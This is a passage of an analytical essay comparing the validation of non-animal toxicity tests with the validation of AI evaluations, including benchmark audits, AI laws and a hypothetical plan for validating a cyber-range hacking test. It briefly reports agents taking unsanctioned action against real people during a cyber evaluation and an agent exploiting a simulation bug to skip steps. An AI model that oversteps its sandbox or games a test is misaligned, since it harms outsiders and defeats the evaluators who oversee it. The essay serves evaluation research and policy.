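The EPA sent companies its first orders to test chemicals in October 2009, 13 years after the Act and 10 years after the deadline. In the meantime it had to develop and validate a set of tests, some of them with the OECD. The deadline could get this work started, but it didn't make it easier to get consistent results from cells in different laboratories.

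During the wait, researchers built computer models that combine results from many quick cell tests to predict whether a chemical acts on the oestrogen or androgen receptor. ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) reports that the EPA now accepts these models in the first tier of the programme.

Congress could have let the EPA use unvalidated tests from the start. The agency would have had data much sooner, but companies could have challenged every unfavourable result by disputing the test. When a legislature requires validated tests that don't yet exist, it chooses, perhaps without realising it, to leave a hazard unexamined until validation is finished.

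### Where the time goes

Some delays arise because nobody decided what the test was for before the first experiment. Many methods start in university laboratories as tools for basic research, and someone notices only later that a regulator might want them. Suppose the Danish company validates its skin test to separate corrosive chemicals from harmless ones, then learns that transport regulators also need to know how severe the burns would be. It would need more data from the laboratories. ICCVAM therefore advises developers to meet the agencies before starting a validation study.

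A clear purpose does not help if the method isn't ready. *Update on OECD GD 34 and ICATM views* (Zuang, 2023), a presentation by a European Commission scientist, lists protocols that developers had not finished and critical steps they had not described. International trials add language barriers and time differences. An expensive trial of an unfinished method can end up finding faults that the developer could have found more cheaply, as happened with the MCF-7 test.

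Money and laboratories are also scarce. A validation study costs $300,000 to $500,000 on average, according to Harrill. Laboratories often blame long delays on the loss of key staff or instruments. Some regions keep their studies local because reference chemicals are hard to send across borders, which makes the results less useful as evidence that the method works abroad.

Research grants often pay for developing a method but not for showing that it works in other laboratories. The co-ordinators who run the OECD's Test Guidelines Programme discussed this at a workshop in December 2022, attended by 56 people from 22 delegations. According to the *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023), they worried that regulators would make little use of methods if nobody funded the work to demonstrate their reproducibility. On 23 January 2023 they publicly called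 for "urgent mobilisation of national and regional resources" for this work.

The statement did not oblige any government to spend money. A second workshop, in December 2023, looked at how validation is funded and organised, and NICEATM's list of its key points includes more public funding, particularly for independent peer review. Some funding has since become available. The US National Institutes of Health has set up a network with companies and non-profits to validate new methods, and it plans to start with four to eight case studies. At Harrill's average cost, eight would cost between $2.4 million and $4 million in total, which is less than ICCVAM spent on the MCF-7 test alone.

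More money would not settle arguments about reference data, because someone still has to decide which chemicals count as harmful. Finding well-documented harmless ones is slow, and software can do little of the work. Zuang also complains that organisers often set arbitrary accuracy targets and take little account of how much the animal test itself varies. A laboratory can then spend months trying to raise accuracy by a few percentage points when the gap reflects errors in the rabbit data.

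The last cause is the need for agreement. A draft guideline can go through up to three rounds of comments, and the co-ordinators usually meet only once a year, so a draft that just misses the April meeting can be delayed by 12 months. Several groups may also review the same validation data, each with its own requests. Zuang's slides call this "moving the goal posts".

Consensus has a purpose, because every country that approves a guideline must accept data produced under it. If a majority could outvote Japan, for example, on whether a new test is reliable, Japan would have less reason to honour the results. Some of the time spent on comments is therefore necessary for Mutual Acceptance of Data to work, but separate reviews of the same evidence are harder to justify.

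### Seven years to write the guidance

The OECD's guidance on validation was itself a slow project, although it is only advisory. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, gives the history in its preamble:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Work begins, two years after the Solna workshop agreed on the principles |
| Late 2001 | The Secretariat circulates a first draft, and eight countries and three other bodies comment |
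| March 2002 | A conference in Stockholm agrees on 40 recommendations for improving the draft |
| March 2003 | A small drafting group meets in Paris to start the revision |
| October 2003 | The Secretariat circulates a second draft and again receives many comments |
| July 2004 | A workshop in Berlin discusses data interpretation procedures |
| October 2004 | Experts meet near Washington to resolve the remaining points |
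| August 2005 | The OECD publishes the document |

Data interpretation procedures and the use of human data were two of the most controversial subjects. Participants in the Berlin workshop agreed on some terms but not on how far data interpretation procedures apply to different types of test. Experts therefore disagreed about substance as well as wording, and a faster timetable might have left those disagreements in the text.

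By the 2020s the guidance was out of date in places. It has only a few paragraphs on combining tests, although many new methods are useful only in combination. In 2023 the co-ordinators took on a revision led by the United States, the Netherlands and the European Commission. If the text goes for approval in the 2027 review cycle, as NICEATM expects, the revision will have taken about four years, and validators will have used the 2005 version for 22 years.

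*Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a congress programme from ESTIV, the European society for cell-based toxicology, says the new version will cover readiness for validation, training, and defined approaches. The project group includes regulators, companies, testing laboratories, statisticians and animal-welfare organisations. That breadth should help the document win acceptance, but it also means more people to satisfy. One question for the group is whether a method always needs a trial with three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals.

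### Performance standards and catch-up validation

Once the OECD has accepted a method, a company with a similar product should not have to repeat the whole process. Performance standards tell it what to match. They have three parts:

- the essential components of the method, such as the type of tissue and the critical steps;
- a minimum list of reference chemicals, chosen from those used to validate the original method;
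- the accuracy and reliability that the new method has to reach on that list.

Testing a similar method against such a standard is called catch-up validation. The EpiDerm skin model went through an early version of it, which used only 24 of the 60 chemicals in the main corrosion study. A method tested this way still needs a formal peer review.

Performance standards also prevent monopolies. The OECD does not want a Test Guideline to force laboratories to buy one company's patented product. It can instead describe the method in general terms and publish the standard, so that competitors can qualify their own versions.

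Validating a test on a short list of chemicals leaves more uncertainty about its accuracy. Suppose a new skin model correctly identifies 11 of 12 corrosive chemicals. Its measured sensitivity is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to almost 100%. Validators have more reason to tolerate this uncertainty the more closely the new model resembles the old one, because what they know about the old one is also evidence about the new one.

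The similarity requirement is also the main limit on performance standards. At the 2022 workshop, the co-ordinators heard that these standards had worked well for direct replacements of an animal test and for methods that share a technology. Newer methods may measure the same biological event in very different ways. Some participants suggested defining the essential components by the biology instead, so that one standard could cover several technologies. The OECD records general agreement that this idea needed concrete examples.

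Some co-ordinators also worried that developers might tune their methods to the listed chemicals. One proposal was to publish a larger pool and let each developer make a selection from it that meets specified criteria. This would make the chemicals easier to obtain, but developers could pick the ones their methods handled best. Preventing that would require an independent body to make the selection.

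### Defined approaches

A cell test that covers only one step towards an allergy may never be accurate enough to replace the mouse test. Defined approaches let it contribute anyway. If three tests are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three tests are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single test. Developers therefore try to combine tests that measure different steps.

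Guideline No. 497 made such combinations acceptable across countries in 2021. The 2025 update let laboratories substitute other tests from the skin-allergy guidelines. It also added SARA-ICE, a statistical model that estimates the dose from which a risk assessment can start. The fixed rule that makes a defined approach predictable also makes it slow to change. Allowing the substitute tests took four years, even though they already had their own guidelines.

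Some planned sets of tests, such as those for harm to the developing brain, contain about 17 or 18 methods. At $300,000 to $500,000 per method, fully validating such a set would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million. Zuang calls it unsustainable to spend as much time and money on each method in a set as on a stand-alone test.

One option would be to approve the combination first and then speed up the guidelines for its parts. Another would be a lighter review for methods that nobody intends to use alone. The co-ordinators showed limited support for lighter reviews at their workshop. Their reluctance seems sensible for a method that strongly influences the final answer, but it is harder to justify for one of 18 methods when the others would usually correct its errors.

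### Readiness criteria and technical validation

Readiness criteria are meant to stop unready methods before they use up a validation budget. The draft templates ask whether the developer has:

- a regulatory use and a biological reason for the test;
- a detailed protocol, with its critical steps and main sources of error;
- a system for managing and checking data;
- evidence that results repeat within the developer's laboratory;
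- results from at least one other laboratory, when the method has reached that stage.

Reviewers would use the templates at several points and could drop a method or send it back at each one. Harrill presents the MCF-7 test as the reason to have the templates. A cheap check with a second laboratory might have exposed the difference in procedure before the main study began, but only if the people running the check had noticed it.

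The co-ordinators mostly thought their existing procedure for judging proposals worked well. They wanted better communication with developers, and they warned against criteria so detailed that they would soon go out of date. A checklist could also become one more review in a process that already has too many. It saves time only if validators use it to reject unready methods early, or if it replaces a later step.

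"Technical validation" goes further. Under this proposal, a method would have to rest on sound biology, give repeatable results within one laboratory, and transfer to a second, while large ring trials would matter less. Zuang calls these trials the most expensive and time-consuming part of a validation study, and argues that their results often reflect the quality of the laboratories more than that of the method.

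Zuang's figures for skin allergy tests offer some support:

| Test | Same result within one laboratory | Same result between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| ADRA | 100% | 100% |
| kDPRA | 96% | 88% |
| U-SENS | 90% | 84% |
| IL-8 Luc | 88% | 88% |
| DPRA | 85% | 80% |
| h-CLAT | 80% | 80% |

For these tests, the second figure is never more than eight points below the first, so a validator who knew only the first could have made a fair guess at the second. But the table includes only tests that completed validation, which leaves out the failed MCF-7 test, so it is a poor basis for judging the value of ring trials. The figures also come from the finished methods, some of which had needed repeated trials and new protocols.

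Transferring a simple method to only one new laboratory seems a reasonable compromise, and some validation studies already use only two or three. A single transfer can miss faults that depend on local supplies or habits, so regulators would take a larger risk by accepting a definitive test on this basis than by accepting a component of a defined approach.

### Validating for one stated use

Under ICCVAM's 2024 report, the developer of a test first states how people will use its results, such as "to choose which solvents to study first". ICCVAM calls this the context of use, and it determines how much evidence the test needs. A test for choosing which solvents to study might pass with much less evidence than one used to clear them for sale. Independent reviewers then check whether the test reflects the relevant biology, how well it performs technically, whether the data are trustworthy, and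 whether outsiders can see how the developer got the results.

The report replaces criteria that ICCVAM had used since 1997. It describes the older model of validation as flexible in principle but slow and expensive, and says that passing a ring trial does not make a method permanently "validated". At the advisers' 2025 meeting, Kristie Sullivan of the Institute for In Vitro Sciences also said that validation was too slow and the bar too high. Her institute has tested with non-animal methods for three decades, so it has experience of the problem and stands to benefit from their wider acceptance.

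The drawback of the context-of-use approach is that acceptance for one use may not carry over to another. ICCVAM acknowledges that agencies work under different laws, and that one country may reject a method that another accepts for the same purpose. A company could validate its test quickly for the EPA and then have to justify it again to Japanese regulators. Test Guidelines exist largely to prevent this repetition. The approach therefore speeds up the first acceptance but may delay later ones.

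Flexible standards are also harder to predict than a fixed list of requirements, which can be too demanding but which a developer can plan for. Another adviser at the 2025 meeting, Patricia Silveyra, described researchers' fear that including an unvalidated method in a grant application would hurt their chances, because they didn't know how reviewers would judge it. The 2005 guidance already called for validation to be "flexible and adaptable", so ICCVAM's new report, which recommends flexibility but does not bind agencies, may change little unless they act on it.

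Van der Zalm and colleagues proposed a closely related framework in 2022, and ICCVAM adapted its own list from it. The framework has five parts: fitness for purpose, human biological relevance, technical characterisation, data integrity and transparency, and independent review. Developers still have to show that a test is accurate, but the clearest difference from traditional validation is that they don't necessarily have to do so by comparing its results with animal data.

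This could save years when the animal data are poor or missing. However, "relevant to human biology" has no pass mark. Two regulators can at least agree that a test matches 85% of mouse results, but they may need longer to agree on whether a sheet of cells is enough like a person's skin. ICCVAM keeps the comparison with animal data where it is possible and appropriate, but allows that the new method may be the better one. That seems safer, because a disagreement can reveal a fault in either test.

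None of these remedies has yet made non-animal testing routine for most hazards. OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* says regulators can do without animal tests only for effects such as skin and eye damage and skin allergy.

### How long two AI benchmarks lasted

A toxicity test that takes 10 years to validate can still be useful for decades afterwards. AI benchmarks have much shorter lives.

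SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to fix a fault in the code, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI had experienced software developers screen the problems before release, so the benchmark was checked more than most. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, covers the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

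The auditors looked at 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Because the auditors chose problems where faults were likely, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 16.4% of the set would be faulty. A very capable model could lose marks on those 82 problems for writing a correct solution that the tests reject, while a model that had memorised the expected solution would pass.

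FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. On 12 June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026) as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and went on to solve the one problem that no model had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

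Neither benchmark would have lasted through the shortest route to a Test Guideline in Kovatch's figures:

| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2024 | July 2025 |
| Lost its value for the best models | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Useful life | About 18 months | About 14 months |
| End of a 40-month validation begun on release | December 2027 | November 2028 |
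| Time between loss of value and end of validation | 22 months | 26 months |

The US Food and Drug Administration has a much quicker process, called ISTAND, for approving new drug development tools. Its targets for reviewing the three sets of documents a developer must submit add up to 19 months, plus up to 30 days for a first look at each. That is still longer than either benchmark lasted, and it excludes the time the developer needs for experiments.

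FrontierMath was corrected 11 months after launch, and the corrected set then remained useful for only about three months. A developer that had based a safety decision on the original scores would have learned of the errors after most of the benchmark's useful life had passed.

### Which remedies would help a test that expires

Readiness criteria look the most useful, because they work at the start, when a test has its whole life ahead of it. Suppose reviewers had checked 30 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified before its release. If 16.4% of the problems were faulty, the chance of drawing at least one would have been:

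1 − 0.836³⁰ = 99.5%

For a set with errors in 42% of its problems, checking 10 would have given about the same chance. Such a check could take days or weeks. But the reviewers would have to recognise the faults, and the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified evidently missed many. Research-level mathematics is even harder to check, because only a few specialists may be able to find the mistake in a given problem.

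Catch-up validation compares a new test with one that has already been validated, and AI evaluators don't yet have a fully validated test. If they did, the method could suit a field that replaces its tests every year or two, because a new set of problems would only need to match the old one on a short list of reference models. But a replacement usually also has to be harder than the old test. Models that solve nearly everything on the old test might solve only a few problems on the new one, while weaker models solve none, so there may be few models that allow a proper comparison. The method would work better for a replacement of the same difficulty, which evaluators might need if the old problems had leaked.

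Defined approaches could spread the risk because they combine several tests, which are unlikely to expire in the same month. But when one did expire, the rule for combining them would need to be checked again. If each check took four years, as the update to Guideline No. 497 did, several of the tests would have expired by the end of it. Evaluators would need a rule, set in advance, for replacing a test.

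Stating a narrow use for a test would help immediately, because weaker claims need less evidence. A developer might be able to show within a few months that a high score on a hacking test justifies further investigation. Showing that a low score makes a model safe to release would take much longer, and by then the test may be out of date. Stating a narrow use would also do less harm to international acceptance for AI than for chemicals, since no country is obliged to accept another's AI results anyway.

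Independent review and data checks would be the easiest parts of van der Zalm and colleagues' five-part framework to apply to AI evaluations. Toxicologists save the most time by sometimes relying on known human biology instead of collecting years of comparison data. That part would be the hardest to apply, because AI evaluators have no similarly detailed account of how a model's ability to answer test questions leads to real harm.

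More money would let evaluators hire specialists and run several checks at once. It would not have kept FrontierMath Tier 4 useful for longer, because models became able to solve it. Keeping problems secret might have helped SWE-bench Verified, where leaked answers were part of the trouble, but secrecy doesn't slow real improvement in models.

A validation that finishes late still has some value. If evaluators learned in 2027 that a test used in 2025 had missed half of the dangerous models, regulators could re-examine the models it had cleared, some of which would probably still be in use. A test that has become too easy for the best models can also still measure smaller and cheaper ones, as long as those models have not memorised the answers.

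## What a validation pipeline for AI evaluations would require

Several laws already depend on AI evaluations, although evaluators have not solved the problem of tests that expire and there is no agreed way to show that an evaluation works.

### What the laws already assume

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The clause does not name a protocol or a body to write one. The requirements that protocols be standardised and state of the art also conflict, because a protocol becomes standard once many evaluators have agreed on it, and by then the best models may have outgrown it, as they outgrew FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months.

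Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as internally valid if its result is true in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method, externally valid if the result holds outside the test, and reproducible if evaluators get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

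These properties are close to what toxicologists call reliability and relevance, but a regulator needs numbers to enforce them. When the organisers of a ring trial ask for 80% agreement between laboratories, anyone can check whether a test passed. The network's summary of the Code contains no such figure.

American states have concentrated on who does the evaluating. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but the paper lists no authority that decides who is competent. If auditors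 also have to choose their own methods, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate verification organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers do not have to hire one. Documented methods would partly meet the OECD's requirement for a detailed protocol, but documentation does not ensure that a method is good.

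Many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards and refer to existing federal, state and international guidance. Two proposals deal with methods more directly. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require audits every six months and ask a centre in the Department of Commerce to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. A bill in Ohio would allow the state to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods become obsolete.

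### Guidance on running a test

The centre named in the federal bill is part of NIST, the US standards agency. On 30 January 2026 it published a first draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The network's document still cited the draft in July, and NIST's list of AI announcements in late November does not appear to include a final version. Even a final version would be voluntary. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

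The network's document builds on AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure, then record what each benchmark claims to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. They should read some of the questions themselves and check whether the test is too easy for the best models and whether the answers may have leaked. If software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample, as the institutes did in their February 2025 exercise.

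The document also advises evaluators to always grade different models in the same way. It allows them to prompt the models differently when they want to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

But the document leaves out a great deal:

- how to build a new evaluation;
- how to interpret the results;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
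- tests of agents that use tools;
- assessments that need an expert in the field;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, which are a newer type.

The network notes that many of its practices also suit agents and refers readers to other guidance on several of these subjects. Still, the document doesn't cover the institutes' own hacking tasks or the laboratory trial with novices. It also leaves out interpretation, which is important because the OECD expects a test method to come with a data interpretation procedure. Without one, two evaluators could follow every step, both find that a model broke into 12 of 40 computer networks, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

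NIST has started to fill some of the gaps. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which is open for comment until 22 February. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and illustrates them with results from 22 language models.

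In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing programme, AITE. Developers can volunteer a model for testing on data they have not seen, and NIST supplies the same data, metrics and scoring to everyone (NIST, 2026). This is closer to a common test than any of the guidance. Users are meant to customise TEVV-Athlon, a framework NIST announced in August. That may suit a company assessing its own product, but results from two customised versions may not be comparable.

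Most of these documents resemble the OECD's Guidance Document 34 more than a Test Guideline, because they give general advice on how to evaluate well rather than approve a test for a particular use.

### Who could validate the tests

In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce of independent researchers to write and update standards for evaluations. They suggest placing it within the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the AI Act creates. Besides the three properties now in the Code, they want evaluations to be portable, so that different organisations can run the same one without much extra engineering. This is roughly what toxicologists call transferability. They name the EU's chemical law, REACH, as one of several examples from other industries.

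They also warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this fast. The OECD took seven years to write its guidance on validation, which supports their point. But standards that change too often would make results hard to compare, so a taskforce would have to keep old versions and record which one each evaluator used.

Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among several bodies, much as chemical regulators do:

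| Job | Chemicals | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Study whether a method works | ECVAM, ICCVAM and NICEATM | "Validation institutions", such as NIST or a university laboratory |
| Set common requirements | OECD countries | A standards body |
| Run the tests | Laboratories under GLP | Independent verification organisations |
| Check those who run the tests | National GLP inspectors | A designation and oversight body |
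| Pay for shared methods and repeat tests | Mostly governments and test developers, often too little | Compulsory fees from AI companies, held in a separate fund |

The funding proposal addresses a problem that has delayed many toxicity tests. Part of the fund would pay for reusable methods, and a protected reserve would pay for repeating evaluations. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would benefit from the fund, but it is hard to see who else would reliably pay for this work.

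Requirements for evaluators would come in phases. At first, the oversight body would judge evaluators on what it can already check, such as their expertise and record-keeping. Chemical regulators also began with record-keeping. During this phase, evaluators would disclose when no validated method exists for a question, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a proper finding. Once validated methods exist, evaluators would have to use them. The first phase might never end, though, because licensed evaluators have little reason to want harder requirements.

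### Defining a test: the 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent works alone through many steps towards a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. One test is a simulated network attack with 32 steps. ECVAM's seven modules for validating toxicity tests could also organise the validation of this cyber range test. A hypothetical plan shows what that would involve.

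The first step is to define the test. Its purpose could be "to measure how often a specified AI system completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed budget". This would not cover attacks on real companies' networks, so the validators would not need records of real attacks, which are scarce. A regulator could still use the result to decide which models to examine more closely.

The protocol would fix the network, the harness, the tools, the number of runs and the token budget, say 100 million tokens per run. It would also state what makes a run invalid. Before each batch of runs, a script that follows a known solution would attack the network as a positive control. If the script failed, the network would be broken and the batch would not count. The protocol would also need strict isolation rules, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported that agents took unsanctioned action against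 real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

The data interpretation procedure might count a run as a success if the agent completes all 32 steps. The organisers have to decide in advance how to score awkward cases. For example, an agent might find a bug in the simulation and jump from step 9 to step 30, reaching the goal by a route that a real network would not offer. The organisers could count such a run as a failure but report how often this happened, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the rule, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

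### Repeat runs

The next module is repeatability within one laboratory. Suppose a model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. To find the limits of a 95% confidence interval, a statistician looks for the two rates at which a result this extreme would be unlikely:

Lower limit: the rate at which 3 or more successes in 10 runs have a 2.5% chance = 6.7%

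Upper limit: the rate at which 3 or fewer successes in 10 runs have a 2.5% chance = 65.2%

The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. At the bottom of that range, an attacker would need about 15 attempts for each success, and at the top fewer than two. More runs narrow the interval, though slowly:

| Successes | Runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 12 | 40 | 17% to 47% |
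| 30 | 100 | 21% to 40% |

The laboratory should also record how many steps the agent completed in each run. This is more informative than counting successes, since a run that ends at step 31 is very different from one that ends at step 2. If ten runs reached 22 steps on average with a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval for the average would be about 22 ± 6. However, an average of 22 is not twice as good as an average of 11, because some steps are much harder than others. An agent that gets stuck at step 8 also never attempts the remaining 24.

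Laboratories could save money by doing more runs only where they are needed. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation until the estimate is precise enough. The protocol would have to include the stopping rule, because otherwise evaluators could stop when the score suited them.

### A second laboratory

To show that the test transfers, another institute would build the network from the written protocol, run the known solution and practise on a model whose results it can see. The two laboratories would start a blind comparison only after these steps. An organiser could send both laboratories three models under code names: one that rarely gets past the early steps, one that sometimes finishes, and one that usually does. If no downloadable model can finish the attack, a developer would have to give both laboratories the same version of a private model.

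Ten runs per model would be too few for this comparison. If a model's true success rate is 30% at both laboratories, each would have a 15% chance of seeing one success or none and a 15% chance of seeing five or more, so nobody could tell a faulty set-up from chance. Each laboratory would need about 93 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 50%. With 100 runs each, two laboratories with the same true rate would get results less than 13 percentage points apart in 95% of comparisons, so the organisers might set a limit of 15 points before the trial begins.

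British and American evaluators already work together on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents their joint evaluation of a Chinese model. (CAISI is the earlier name of NIST's centre.) But a joint evaluation doesn't measure reproducibility, which would require repeating the evaluation separately.

### Reference models and the limits of the test

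The hacking test only claims to measure success at a simulated attack, so for the module on predictive capacity its validators would check something modest, which is whether scores rise with hacking ability as judged by other evidence. They could train one model into five versions of increasing skill, and confirm the differences with separate tasks marked by human specialists. If the attack scores had nothing to do with skill, the chance of ranking all five correctly would be:

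1 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 0.8%

A correct ranking would therefore be good evidence that the test detects large differences in skill. The validators should repeat the exercise with a second family of models, since versions of one model may share a quirk that makes them easy to rank. Even two perfect rankings would not show that a model could break into a hospital whose staff are watching the network. A regulator who wanted to claim that would need a separate validation with different reference cases.

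The applicability domain would cover agents that use the specified harness, on networks like the simulated one, within the fixed budget. Kalkar and colleagues call a similar idea an evaluation boundary. A finding would apply only to the version, tools, users and conditions that the evaluator examined, and the report would list what the evaluator left out. An updated model would need a new assessment.

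Performance standards would matter when the network needs replacing because it has leaked or because models have started to finish every run. They would list the essential components of the test, such as the kinds of step and the positive control, along with a set of reference models and how closely those models' scores on a new network must match their old ones. The UK AI Security Institute has compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Divided evenly, that is about nine runs per model on each range. For a single model with a 30% success rate, chance alone could make the two scores differ by more than 40 points, so a study to qualify a replacement would need more runs. A deliberately harder network could not match the old scores, so it would need much of the validation again.

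### What it might cost

The plan requires 600 runs to compare results between laboratories (three models, 100 runs each, at two laboratories) and 200 for the reference models (two families of five, 20 runs each). The first laboratory's 300 runs also provide the repeatability data. If the 100 million tokens in each run cost $500, which is only an assumption, the 800 runs would cost about $400,000, excluding staff time. That is similar to the laboratory costs of validating a toxicity test.

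The time needed is a rougher guess:

| Stage | Guess |
|---|---|
| Write the protocol and fix faults | 1 to 2 months |
| Transfer the test to a second laboratory | 1 month |
| Run the blind comparison and the reference models | 1 month |
| Independent analysis and review | 2 months |
| Total | 5 to 6 months |

A test that stayed useful for 14 months would have eight or nine months left after validation. The plan is much faster than the OECD's shortest route of 40 months, partly because evaluators can copy a network in minutes and run many attacks at once, while toxicologists have to wait for tissue to be grown and shipped. It also skips the slow process of getting dozens of governments to agree, so none of them would be obliged to accept the result. Training the reference models could easily take longer than the time given in the table.

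### Whether the law should wait for validation

One might argue that the law should not rely on an AI evaluation until someone has validated it, because validation would find any errors. When the law relies on a wrong result, it either exposes the public to a danger or burdens a company for nothing.

Validated tests can be wrong, as EPISKIN sometimes was in the skin corrosion study, and so can unvalidated ones, such as the test that produced Singapore's first mathematics score. Validation estimates how often a test is wrong and in which cases, so that a regulator can allow for its errors.

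The harm from a wrong result depends on how the law uses it. If a high score requires a developer to do another week of tests, a false alarm delays the developer by a week, but a mistake could do far more harm if a low score lets the developer drop its safeguards. Connecticut's pilot programme is closer to the second case because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The argument for waiting is strong there, since a company could use a flawed test against the people its product had harmed.

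Validation would find only some of the errors in AI evaluations. Two laboratories could discover a faulty set-up within months. But checking whether low scores mean that a model is harmless requires confirmed cases of harm, and the test may become outdated before there are enough of them. A rule requiring full validation could therefore keep regulators from ever using some tests.

The argument also assumes that regulators have something better to rely on in the meantime. A regulator who sets a hacking test aside still has to decide what to do about the model, and will probably turn to the developer's assurances or expert judgement, but nobody has validated those either. Experts did badly at predicting the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

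Waiting for validation can leave a risk unmeasured for a long time, as it did in the EPA's endocrine screening programme. It would also reward developers for keeping a test unvalidated. A company that expected to do badly could dispute the method and withhold the models that validators need, and it would face no legal requirements until the dispute was settled.

A good argument for waiting, though, is that a bad test is hard to remove once the law depends on it. Scientists were still documenting the rabbit eye test's poor reproducibility decades after the OECD adopted it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring evaluations in the statute but letting an agency choose the tests and review its choice every year. A company could still fairly object if a regulator fined it or banned its model based only on an unvalidated score.

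### Caution without proof of safety

One compromise is to take precautions when an unvalidated test indicates a hazard, but never to accept a negative result as proof of safety. ICCVAM's 2001 draft took this approach to skin corrosion tests, following negative results with an animal test.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test raises a false alarm on 20% of the harmless ones. Nobody knows what share of the dangerous ones it catches. The chance that a model is dangerous after each result would be:

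| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 28% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 35% | 0.7% |

In every row, a high score raises the probability of danger above the original 10%, so a closer look seems justified. After a low score, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 1 in 145 to 1 in 13, and a regulator without validation data can't tell where in that range it falls.

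High scores can mislead too. If the test flags 70% of dangerous models but also half of the harmless ones, a model with a high score has only a 13% chance of being dangerous. But people investigate after an alarm and can discover that it was false, whereas after a false reassurance they usually stop looking and don't find the mistake.

The first precautions should therefore be light and temporary. A high score could lead to a second evaluation by someone else, or to a limited release while evaluators investigate. Blocking a model permanently would require better evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that sets a much higher bar even for a first response. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This bar protects developers from false alarms, but an evaluation would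 need very strong evidence of external validity to meet it. The government might therefore have to wait almost as long as if the law required validated tests.

A rule under which test results can only count against developers gives them a reason to test badly. If a high score brings delay and a low score brings no benefit, a company will be tempted to use a weak harness or a small budget. The law would have to set a minimum level of testing effort or require someone else to run the test. It could also give developers some credit for a low score, as one piece of evidence among several, if an outside evaluator had tried hard to get a high one.

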